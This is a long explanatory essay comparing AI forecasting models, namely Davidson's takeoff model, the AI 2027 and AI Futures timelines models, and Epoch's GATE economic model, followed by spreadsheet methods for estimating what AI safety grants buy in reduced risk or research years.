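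But growth would not stay constant, because AI would increasingly do the research that improves chips and algorithms. Davidson divided research and the rest of the economy into tasks and let AI take over a growing share of them. The tasks left to people limit the benefit. If AI instantly does half of a project's work and people do the other half, the project finishes only twice as fast. Davidson let laboratories partly compensate by doing more of the work AI is good at and less of the work it is bad at. He also assumed that investors put more money into AI once it becomes clearly valuable, and that each further improvement in chips or algorithms is harder to find.

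Feedback shortens takeoff. For example, if the first order of magnitude takes a year and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before, four orders of magnitude take about 2.5 years instead of four years. Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25%, shorter than three years at about 50%, and shorter than ten years at about 80%.

The training requirement has the largest effect on the arrival date, and the gap has the largest effect on takeoff speed. The two inputs are linked. Today's systems must be below the 20% level, so if full automation needs only a little more compute than they used, the gap must also be small. Early arrival and fast takeoff therefore go together in this model, as in Forethought's analysis.

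Davidson's two milestones are also hard to observe. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. That figure isn't directly comparable to Davidson's 20% milestone, because it covers supervised research at one company, while his milestone covers cognitive work across the economy. Later forecasting models mostly use milestones that are easier to check inside an AI company.

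### The AI 2027 model and the length of tasks

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence. The group also published the timelines model behind the scenario, with its code, so outsiders could check the equations as well as the dates. The model has had more public testing than any other of its kind.

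The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two versions extrapolated the time horizons of AI systems, as measured by the nonprofit METR. METR gives AI systems tasks and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is how long experts need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is much shorter because the system must succeed more often.

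If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until AI reaches a required horizon is the number of doublings times the length of each. AI 2027 also included a "superexponential" option, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings take

**T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1**

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 10*T*. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months.

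There are two reasonable arguments for the option. An AI may need far fewer new skills to go from one-year projects to two-year projects than from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. And human experts can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matches them should not have a fixed maximum horizon. These arguments support some acceleration, but they don't show that it is 10% per doubling or that it has already begun.

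The model's two versions gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, one of the model's main developers, expected 2030 because he allowed for errors and factors it left out.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about this curve. Because the curve has a built-in date at which the horizon becomes infinite, the forecast depends far more on the equation than on measurements of present ability. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and the first doubling takes five months. Starting from 15 minutes, steady doubling takes about 47 months and the superexponential version about 31. If the starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, less than one second, steady doubling would take 50 months longer, but the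 superexponential version would take only 12 months longer.

titotal also found problems in the code. The group's write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation behind the headline forecast did not use the fit. A superexponential curve that the group had shown in public also differed from the one in the model. And although the simulation drew many inputs from probability distributions, the 10% acceleration was the same in every superexponential run. The spread of results therefore left out uncertainty about the assumption that mattered most.

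Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, corrected the model and defended the superexponential option as plausible. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. The critique showed that the model's precision was unjustified but not that its dates were wrong, and titotal's objections to the curve would have applied equally to a result of 2040.

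### The AI Futures Model

Around the end of 2025, the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how compute, programmers and AI tools together speed up research. It forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that the company would rather keep than its whole human research staff. Top-expert-dominating AI at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group now defines AGI this way.

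The superexponential assumption remained as an adjustable parameter and still had a large effect on the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The same note offers a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, which is less detailed but makes it easier to see why it gives the date it does.

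In April 2026 the group brought its forecasts forward. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited faster growth in METR's measurements as one reason and shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this second change brings the date forward by about six months, though it was not based on new data about what an automated coder requires.

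By August the group had concluded that time horizons were a weak basis for the forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The update adds two ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The group gives uplift the most weight.

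The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32 adds less than four months, but lowering present uplift to 1.04, which he considered close to a lower bound, raises the total to 44 months. The required level matters much less than it did with time horizons. The main uncertainty is now how much AI helps programmers today, which is an improvement because researchers can measure it.

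Uplift is not yet measured well. Anthropic employees estimated it at about 4x in surveys, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the inputs for all three methods himself, and the update acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

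In August, the model also began to simulate the time it takes to train a new system with improved algorithms, which slows takeoff a little and lets users estimate the effect of policies that limit compute. The group clarified that month that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Modellers need this baseline to compare slowdown policies, because if the forecast already allowed for some government intervention, they would count part of a policy's effect twice.

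In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported that all the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
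| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 |
| About January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| About January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

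The rows use different milestones, so not all of them are directly comparable. Even so, Lifland's median date for AGI moved later by four years during 2025, and a year after that he expected an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027.

### How the forecasts compare with events

The AI Futures Project has graded AI 2027 against events. In April 2026 the group estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70–90%. The details that held up in August included China's share of the world's compute, which the group still thought was around 12%, and the lag of the best Chinese models, which was about six months in the scenario and four in one analysis. But China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and the scenario's largest error was in how much attention the public would pay to AI. The group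 had too little data to check the forecast for the leading Chinese company's compute budget.

#### Benchmarks

Simple extrapolation of benchmark trends has tended to predict too little progress. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five hours for the previous leader. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

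The measurements have also become less precise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly everything in the test. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the trend continued on tasks that a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

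#### Research tasks inside AI companies

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

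*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that these data contradict the forecasts. It finds that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon, and the original AI 2027 scenario is 111 times too high. It also finds that the gap widened between June and October.

The size of the disagreement depends heavily on the success rate chosen. As a rough calculation, fitting a standard S-shaped curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, only slightly slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are extrapolated from just two points per month, but they are close to the 12 minutes implied by one of Naam's comparisons. If the calculation is roughly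 right, agents are getting much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only a little better at reliably finishing short ones. Forecasts that depend on AI working unsupervised should probably use the slower trend.

#### The speed-up of research

The November forecasts depend mainly on one estimate of how much faster AI research has become. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks (measured at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures forecasters converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

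In August, by contrast, the group had judged that research speed-up was much further behind the scenario than most of the other quantities it graded. Part of the change may be real acceleration over the three months, but much of it comes from a new and better-informed estimate. METR's figure also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI also caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is closer.

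Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, also objects that METR's evidence concerns AI that improves AI, while the forecast extends to AI that matches experts in every field. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated but doubt that expertise in every other field will quickly follow, because AI may need data from medicine, business or laboratory work that it cannot get by running experiments on computers. The model treats gaining this expertise as more AI research, so evidence about AI that improves AI automatically brings forward its forecast for AI that matches experts. Tadepalli also thinks part of the speed-up may come from more computing power for experiments rather than from AI assistance.

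#### Dates

None of the main forecast dates can be scored yet. The Direct Approach gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, so its absence is consistent with the forecast. The AI 2027 model's medians for a superhuman coder, 2027 and 2028, are still ahead. Even when the dates pass, a single arrival will provide little evidence of whether a wide probability distribution was well calibrated, so the intermediate measurements will remain the better test. Forecasts of takeoff speed have even less of a track record, since the period that Davidson and the AI Futures Project tried to predict has barely begun, if it has begun at all.

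Anyone using these forecasts to compare interventions should enter separate dates for the automation of AI research and the arrival of broadly superhuman AI. Any gap between the two gives safety researchers time to work with powerful AI assistants, which a single date would leave out. The choice of forecast can also reverse the ranking of interventions. In the four-world example, delay was the better choice if the chance of short timelines exceeded 39%. If "short" means AGI before 2030, someone who adopted Lifland's median of 2035 in November 2025 could well have put the chance below 39%, and someone who adopted the group's forecasts a year later would probably put it above 39%.

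## Adding the economy: Epoch's GATE model

In most timelines models, the modeller supplies the trend in AI spending. But investors spend according to what they expect AI to earn, and what AI earns depends on how much they have already spent. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025, calculates spending and earnings together. Economists call a quantity "endogenous" when a model calculates it instead of taking it as an input.

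GATE models a feedback loop between investment and automation. Investment pays for chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment.

Integrated assessment models of this kind are best known from climate economics, where output causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and higher temperatures damage output. Economists can use such a model to estimate how a carbon tax affects both growth and later emissions. GATE has the same kind of feedback loop but includes no equivalent of climate damage.

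### How the loop works

Effective compute *C* is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can do in a year, *Q*, multiplied by the efficiency of AI software, *S*:

**C = Q × S**

*S* starts at 1 in 2025. Better software helps every existing chip, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips that factories make afterwards. The growth rate of software efficiency depends on yearly research spending, *I*:

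**growth rate of S = θ × I⁰·¹⁴ ÷ S⁰·³²**

The constant θ makes the starting growth rate match recent progress. Ten times the spending speeds up progress by only 38%, partly because researchers get in each other's way and partly because extra money drives up the price of research. Each tenfold improvement in software also roughly halves the growth rate that the same spending buys. A similar equation covers chip design. Growth slows further near fixed limits, and the default limit for software is 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency.

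Buying chips quickly costs extra, which economists call an adjustment cost, because factories and supply chains take years to expand. At GATE's default settings, adding half the existing stock of chips in one year raises the price per chip to 3.75 times the usual level, and adding as many chips as already exist raises it to ten times. In a very fast expansion, sixteen times the spending buys only about twice as many chips.

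The next equation turns compute into automation. Let *X* be the effective compute used in training, adjusted upwards because a model can solve harder problems if it runs for longer. Below a threshold *X*₀, AI can do 10% of tasks. Above a higher threshold *X*₁, it can do all of them. Between the two, the share *f* is

**f = 10% + 90% × (log X − log X₀) ÷ (log X₁ − log X₀)**

The default *X*₁ is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which comes from Cotra's comparisons with the brain. The other defaults put *X*₀ at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute between these levels therefore automates about 15% of all tasks.

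Compute that isn't training AI can run "digital workers". Replacing one person for a year takes 10¹⁵ FLOP on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so at 2025 software efficiency it could replace 30 million people on the easiest task, but replacing one person on the hardest would take about 30 chips.

Output *Y* depends on effective labour *E* and on capital *K*, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment:

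**Y = A × E⁰·⁶⁵ × K⁰·³⁵**

*A* is general productivity. GATE holds it constant, so AI does not speed up science or invention outside AI itself. Effective labour combines the workers on every task, where *nᵢ* is the number of people and digital workers on task *i*:

**E = (average of nᵢ^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)**

The parameter ρ describes how well tasks substitute for one another. In GATE it is always negative, which makes tasks complements. For example, a surplus of legal research does little good if nobody can appear in court. The tasks that AI can't yet do then hold back the whole economy, which economists call a Baumol effect. The default is −0.65, from published estimates for the whole economy, and users can choose a value between −5 and −0.2.

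Much of GATE's behaviour follows from this one equation. Suppose digital workers are unlimited on every automated task and people move freely to the tasks that are left. Effective labour then reaches these multiples of its level without automation:

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.65 (default) | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 64 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 345 | 16 |

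The last part of GATE is a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training AI and running it. Leaving out a small correction for population growth, the planner maximizes

**Σ u(c) ÷ 1.05ᵗ, where u(c) = (1 − c⁻⁰·⁴⁵) ÷ 0.45**

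Here *c* is consumption per person in year *t*, and *u* is utility, a measure of how much good that consumption does. An extra dollar does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, and utility counts about 5% less for each year it is delayed. Because no formula gives the best plan directly, the software starts with a guess at a plan for about 160 simulated years and improves it step by step.

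### One parameter followed round the loop

Suppose adjusted training compute has reached 10³⁰ FLOP. Under the default requirement for full automation, this is still below *X*₀, and AI can do 10% of tasks. If full automation needs only 10³³ FLOP, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, *X*₀ falls as well, because GATE sets it relative to the distance between today's largest training run and *X*₁. AI can then do about 33% of tasks.

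If digital workers are plentiful, effective labour is about 2.1 times as high as under the default. With capital unchanged, that raises output by about 60%.

The planner can now invest more, but the second round of feedback is much weaker than the first. Spending 60% more on software research speeds up progress by about 7%. If the planner was already doubling its number of chips each year, 60% more money adds only about 19% more chips. Most of the difference therefore comes from the assumed link between compute and tasks, and the economic feedback adds to it.

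The planner also knows from the start that automation will come sooner, so it is worth cutting consumption to buy chips years before they produce much. GATE solves all years together, so its figures would differ from these hand calculations, which change one link at a time.

### The default run

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the default run gives world growth of 23% in 2027, against a usual rate of about 3%. Growth can pass 20% when AI is able to do only 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30%, a common definition of explosive growth, AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks. The table above makes these figures less surprising. At the default ρ, raising automation from 10% to 30% nearly doubles the ceiling on effective labour. If that takes three years, the ceiling rises by about 24% a year.

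According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, the world can gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions about research.

GATE's production function implies how wages would behave in a competitive market, although the model does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates. While some tasks still need people, plentiful AI labour makes those people's work more valuable, so average pay would tend to rise with output as long as workers can change jobs. After full automation, a worker is worth no more than the chips that can do the same work. For the hardest task, those chips would cost about $1 million at 2025 prices, or about $10,000 if chips and software each become ten times as efficient.

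Potlogea and Ho report an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. In GATE's starting data, the major AI companies spent around $200 billion in 2024, less than a hundredth of that.

### Which assumptions move the results

In Epoch AI's experience, the inputs that matter most are the compute needed for full automation, the width of the range over which tasks become automatable, and the returns to research on chips and software. According to the documentation, a full sensitivity analysis is still to come, so the published evidence comes from a small number of runs.

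Strengthening the bottlenecks between tasks by lowering ρ had less effect than Potlogea and Ho expected. It usually failed to prevent a large acceleration within the first five simulated years, partly because displaced workers move to the bottlenecked tasks. With half of tasks automated and ρ at −5, effective labour can more than double if workers can change jobs, but rises by only 15% if they can't. Any test should therefore vary labour mobility along with ρ.

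Adjustment costs affect how fast the planner can turn money into chips. The exponent in the cost equation is 4 by default and can range from 3 to 5. Over that range, the price of adding a full stock of chips in one year rises from about 4 times the usual price to 24 times. Higher costs make it better to spread purchases over more years, which delays every later step in the loop.

GATE has three optional additions. The first, investor uncertainty, makes the planner unsure how much AI can ever automate. The second, the "R&D wedge", represents companies that do less research because they capture only part of its benefit. The third stops workers from changing tasks. Potlogea and Ho found that the wedge alone hardly changed investment in 2025. Adding a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks lowered investment from 24% of output to about 15%. With all three additions, growth was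 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks and became explosive around full automation.

When the uncertainty option is on, the true limit on automation is always the highest one that investors consider possible, however unlikely they think it is. Investors can doubt full automation and invest less as a result, but the model can't simulate a case where they give it some chance and it proves impossible. The paper and the documentation also differ on how investors update their beliefs. Suppose investors give a 50% chance that AI can automate at most half of tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that full automation is possible. Once AI has automated more than half of tasks, the chance of full automation rises to 40% under the paper's equation but 45% in the documentation's worked example.

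Surprising results can also be numerical errors, so Epoch AI advises users to change the inputs slightly and see whether the results jump. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a model with more than forty parameters, a clunky solver and additions that can make it especially unstable. In early 2026, its author asked the coding agent Claude Code to rebuild the web version from the GATE paper, and the copy gave far lower growth than the original. He blamed errors in the copy, and he is probably right, but the attempt still shows that it is hard to reproduce the published results from the paper's equations.

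### Reviews from opposite directions

Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, recommended the paper for a leading economics journal. He thought its separate treatment of chip and software improvements would become a benchmark. His main worry was that ρ is fixed. An AI that now helps experienced staff by doing their routine work may later manage or replace them, so the relationship between people and AI will probably change during the period GATE simulates. Epoch AI's paper lists this among its limitations and leaves it for later versions.

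Golub also questioned whether the world does too little AI research. Companies miss out on some of the benefits of their discoveries, but they also avoid most of the harm from the dangers they create, such as loss of control over weapons. The R&D wedge covers only the missed benefits. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that any case for more investment must be weighed against these harms, but GATE provides no way to do this.

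Two other economists, Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. An average that high would need rapid growth in housing, mining and cleaning as well as in software. Potlogea and Ho also consider the figure extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin's criticism of the model's structure is more useful. Using a single ρ makes hedge trimming and bus driving exactly as complementary as washing and cutting hair. They also found no good justification for the curve that converts compute into automation. Epoch AI says in its paper that users could substitute any other curve, and admits that the evidence on the width of the range is weak. This curve is also among the inputs that matter most, so the default growth rates deserve little confidence.

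Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE projected progress that was too slow. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation, and he thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman AI. For example, money is the only input to the software equation, so an AI that does research a hundred times faster than people speeds up progress only by making the world richer, and the exponent of 0.14 shrinks even that effect. In Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, AI does the research directly.

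Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism from both sides supports moderate confidence. That criticism is a reason for wide uncertainty, but it doesn't show that GATE's central results are about right, because the two sides object to different parts of the model. The economy could respond more slowly than GATE assumes while AI research goes faster. Potlogea and Ho concede that in GATE, AI can't rapidly improve its own software unless the whole economy grows at something like 1,000% a year. The model therefore leaves out a takeoff inside laboratories while economic output barely changes, which many safety researchers consider among the most dangerous cases.

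### Why the planner's optimum is not a forecast

Actual investment fell far short of GATE's recommended level for 2025. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If spending had grown as fast, it would have risen from $200 billion in 2024 to $1.25 trillion in 2026, a twentieth of GATE's figure for 2025. Actual spending is probably lower, because a dollar buys more computing power each year.

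However, the chip stock has grown fast by GATE's standards. At the default adjustment costs, if the stock grew 2.5-fold in a year, each new chip would cost well over ten times the usual price. Either chip production is easier to expand than the default implies, or buyers already pay much of that premium.

*How close is AI to taking my job?* still described AI's economic effects as muted in February 2026. World economic growth would have to rise about eightfold within a year to match GATE's default run.

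Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, does not expect anything so fast. In 2025 he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected advanced AI in 2045 or later, according to the interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, though they also expected explosive growth once it came. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. These dates don't contradict GATE, because Epoch AI describes the model's outputs in its documentation as forecasts conditional on all the assumptions holding, not as its own predictions.

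The planner's assumptions differ greatly from an investor's. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If full automation is worth that much annually, bringing it forward by six months is worth $25 trillion to a planner who counts everyone's gains and knows that full automation is possible. A company that expects to capture a twentieth of the gains, and puts the chance of full automation at 50%, would pay at most about $0.6 trillion for the same six months. The planner also has no past commitments, so only adjustment costs limit how fast it can raise investment from a fraction of a percent of world output to 24% in the first year.

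Golub points out that a planner's optimum matches the market outcome if markets are complete and research has no side effects on others. Neither condition holds for AI, so the gap between GATE and reality could have many causes. Potlogea and Ho suggest spillovers, expected regulation and taxes, the cost of robots, and investors' dislike of unfamiliar bets, but cannot say which matters most. They conclude that people should be at least somewhat more inclined to think the world invests too little in AI.

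That conclusion seems too strong. The gap would also be this large if GATE overestimated how much money can speed up automation. To tell which explanation is right, a modeller would first have to make the model reproduce actual spending and growth. Epoch AI's report on its work in 2025 lists calibration with real-world data as still to do.

### Comparing interventions with GATE

GATE has no catastrophe term in the 2025 paper, the documentation or the three optional additions. The planner maximizes consumption, and more capable AI never reduces it. This structure determines the answers to some policy questions whatever inputs the user chooses. For example, a cap on training runs only removes options from the planner, so in the basic version of GATE, the best plan with a cap can't be better than the best plan without one.

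Users can still represent subsidies or taxes on AI research, taxes on hardware, and caps on large training runs. GATE is useful for estimating how much delay these policies cause and what they cost. For example, a cap of 10²⁹ FLOP on effective compute stops automation at roughly 24% of tasks, given the default assumption that running models for longer is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 300. A real law would more likely limit actual operations. If software then became 10,000 times as efficient, the same cap would allow about 85% of tasks to be automated. Algorithmic progress would undo most of the restriction unless regulators kept lowering the limit.

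An analyst could run GATE with and without a policy, then record the change in consumption and in the date when AI can do, say, half of all tasks. The delay shows how far the policy moves probability from short-timeline worlds to long ones, and the lost consumption is part of its cost. Estimates of the risk in each world have to come from another model. The analyst can then use GATE to compare policies that produce the same delay. If a hardware tax and a training cap each delay automation by two years, the one that reduces consumption less is better, provided that both delays are equally good for safety. They may not be, because a hardware tax leaves fewer chips for safety experiments than a training cap does.

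GATE can't rank a grant for alignment research against an auditing law or a treaty between rivals. It doesn't model alignment difficulty or separate companies or countries, and all its compute goes to training AI or running it on economic tasks.

Adding a catastrophe term would take more than one new parameter. The obvious method is to multiply each year's utility by the probability that no catastrophe has happened yet, but the model would then also need a value for being alive at all, compared with being richer. GATE's utility function is zero when consumption equals one unit, so the value it implies would depend on whether the modeller measured consumption in dollars or thousands of dollars. The choice of unit currently has no effect on the plan the model produces.

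The shape of the utility function would also matter. With the default setting, a tenfold rise in consumption gives people about 65% of the extra utility that unlimited growth could give them. Further growth could add only the remaining 35% or so, while a catastrophe would take away everything. Even a modest risk of catastrophe from faster development could therefore reverse the advice to put a quarter of world output into AI.

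## Estimating what a safety programme buys in a spreadsheet

Neither GATE nor timelines models include grants, so a foundation can't look up a grant's effect in them. Most people who try to estimate that effect use a spreadsheet or a short program that works like one.

### From dollars to basis points

The calculation requires estimates of what the programme costs, what it produces, how much of that would not have happened without it, how far the extra output lowers the risk, and what the reduction is worth.

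Suppose, as an invented example, that the baseline risk is 20% and that each doubling of safety research removes a tenth of that baseline, which is two percentage points or 200 basis points. The $20 million pays for 1% more research. A 1% increase is only about 0.014 of a doubling, so the grant saves

**200 × log₂(1.01) ≈ 2.9 basis points**

at a price of about $7 million each.

If three quarters of the work would have happened anyway, perhaps because another funder would have paid for it, the grant adds only 0.25% more research. It then saves about 0.7 basis points, and the cost rises to $28 million per basis point.

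| Cell | Value in the example | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20 million | Budgets and accounts |
| Output | 1% more research | A count of staff and projects, and a rough figure for the size of the field |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 25% | Interviews or a comparison group at best, usually judgment |
| Effect on risk | A tenth of the baseline per doubling | A guess |
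| Value of a basis point | Left open | Ethics, and a forecast of humanity's future |

A 20% cost overrun would raise the price from $28 million to about $33 million. If doubling research removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, the price rises to $280 million. The programme's cost can be checked against its accounts, but nobody has measured how doubling safety research affects the number of catastrophes.

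### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and trains researchers, commissioned models of its own programmes and similar ones. The models measure the programmes' output in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), but don't estimate its effect on risk. One QARY is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how AI systems handle inputs designed to fool them.

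The model counts a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist. Each year of delay makes research worth 20% less. For each participant, the model multiplies hours, role, ability, relevance, productivity, the time discount and the chance of staying in AI, then adds up the product over 60 years. The benefit is the difference between the totals with and without the programme.

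The CAIS documentation begins with a simplified case. A $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do so spend 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
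|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
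| For comparison: one scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

(Trojans are hidden flaws that somebody plants in an AI system.) In the last row, one calendar year of work counts as 84 QARYs because the model sets the scientist's ability at ten times the average and the topic's relevance at ten times that of adversarial robustness.

In the model, the social event is 170 times as cost-effective as paying the scientist. At about $15 per guest, $5,200 pays for roughly 350 guests, so 150 QARYs is about 0.4 QARYs per guest. The modellers tried to count everyone who stayed longer than five minutes. Many guests were professors, and the modellers assumed that the event would make their work very slightly more relevant for years afterwards.

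The model of the trojan prize shows how hard that would be to check. It assumes that half of the entrants' later research would have been on trojans anyway, and that the prize raises this share to 51%. If each person either works on trojans or doesn't, a standard sample-size formula gives about 39,000 people in each of two groups to detect such a change reliably. The prize cost about $300 per participant, which implies only a couple of hundred participants.

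Staff who had run the events supplied the figures, and CAIS adjusted them for consistency. One reader complained of having no sense of where these estimates came from. The modellers agreed that the method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of similar people who had not taken part.

How students compare with professionals depends on the discount rate. At 20% a year, one research year today is worth about six research years eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more useful each year would value a year today at 0.23 of a year then. The two views differ 26-fold on the value of the same student. CAIS justified its rate by arguing that a few pioneers can influence hundreds of successors while a research field is young, and noted that others would rather wait until there are more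 advanced systems to study.

CAIS estimated benefits in research years because converting them to basis points of extinction risk would have required strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. If every programme under comparison produces research, the same conversion rate applies to all of them and doesn't affect their ranking. Organizers can also count a programme's researchers within a few years, but they can't observe a change in extinction risk.

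The relevance weights reintroduce part of the problem, because weighting one topic a hundred times as heavily as another means judging how much more it would reduce the risk. The modellers found that switching between two plausible views on relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit by three orders of magnitude.

The unit also excludes work by anyone who isn't a researcher, such as a lobbyist or a government official, so the models can't compare a stipend with a law. To make that comparison, a funder has to estimate how much risk a QARY removes. If $50 million of lobbying reduces risk by one basis point, undergraduate stipends are equally cost-effective if the 17,000 QARYs that the same money buys also reduce it by one basis point.

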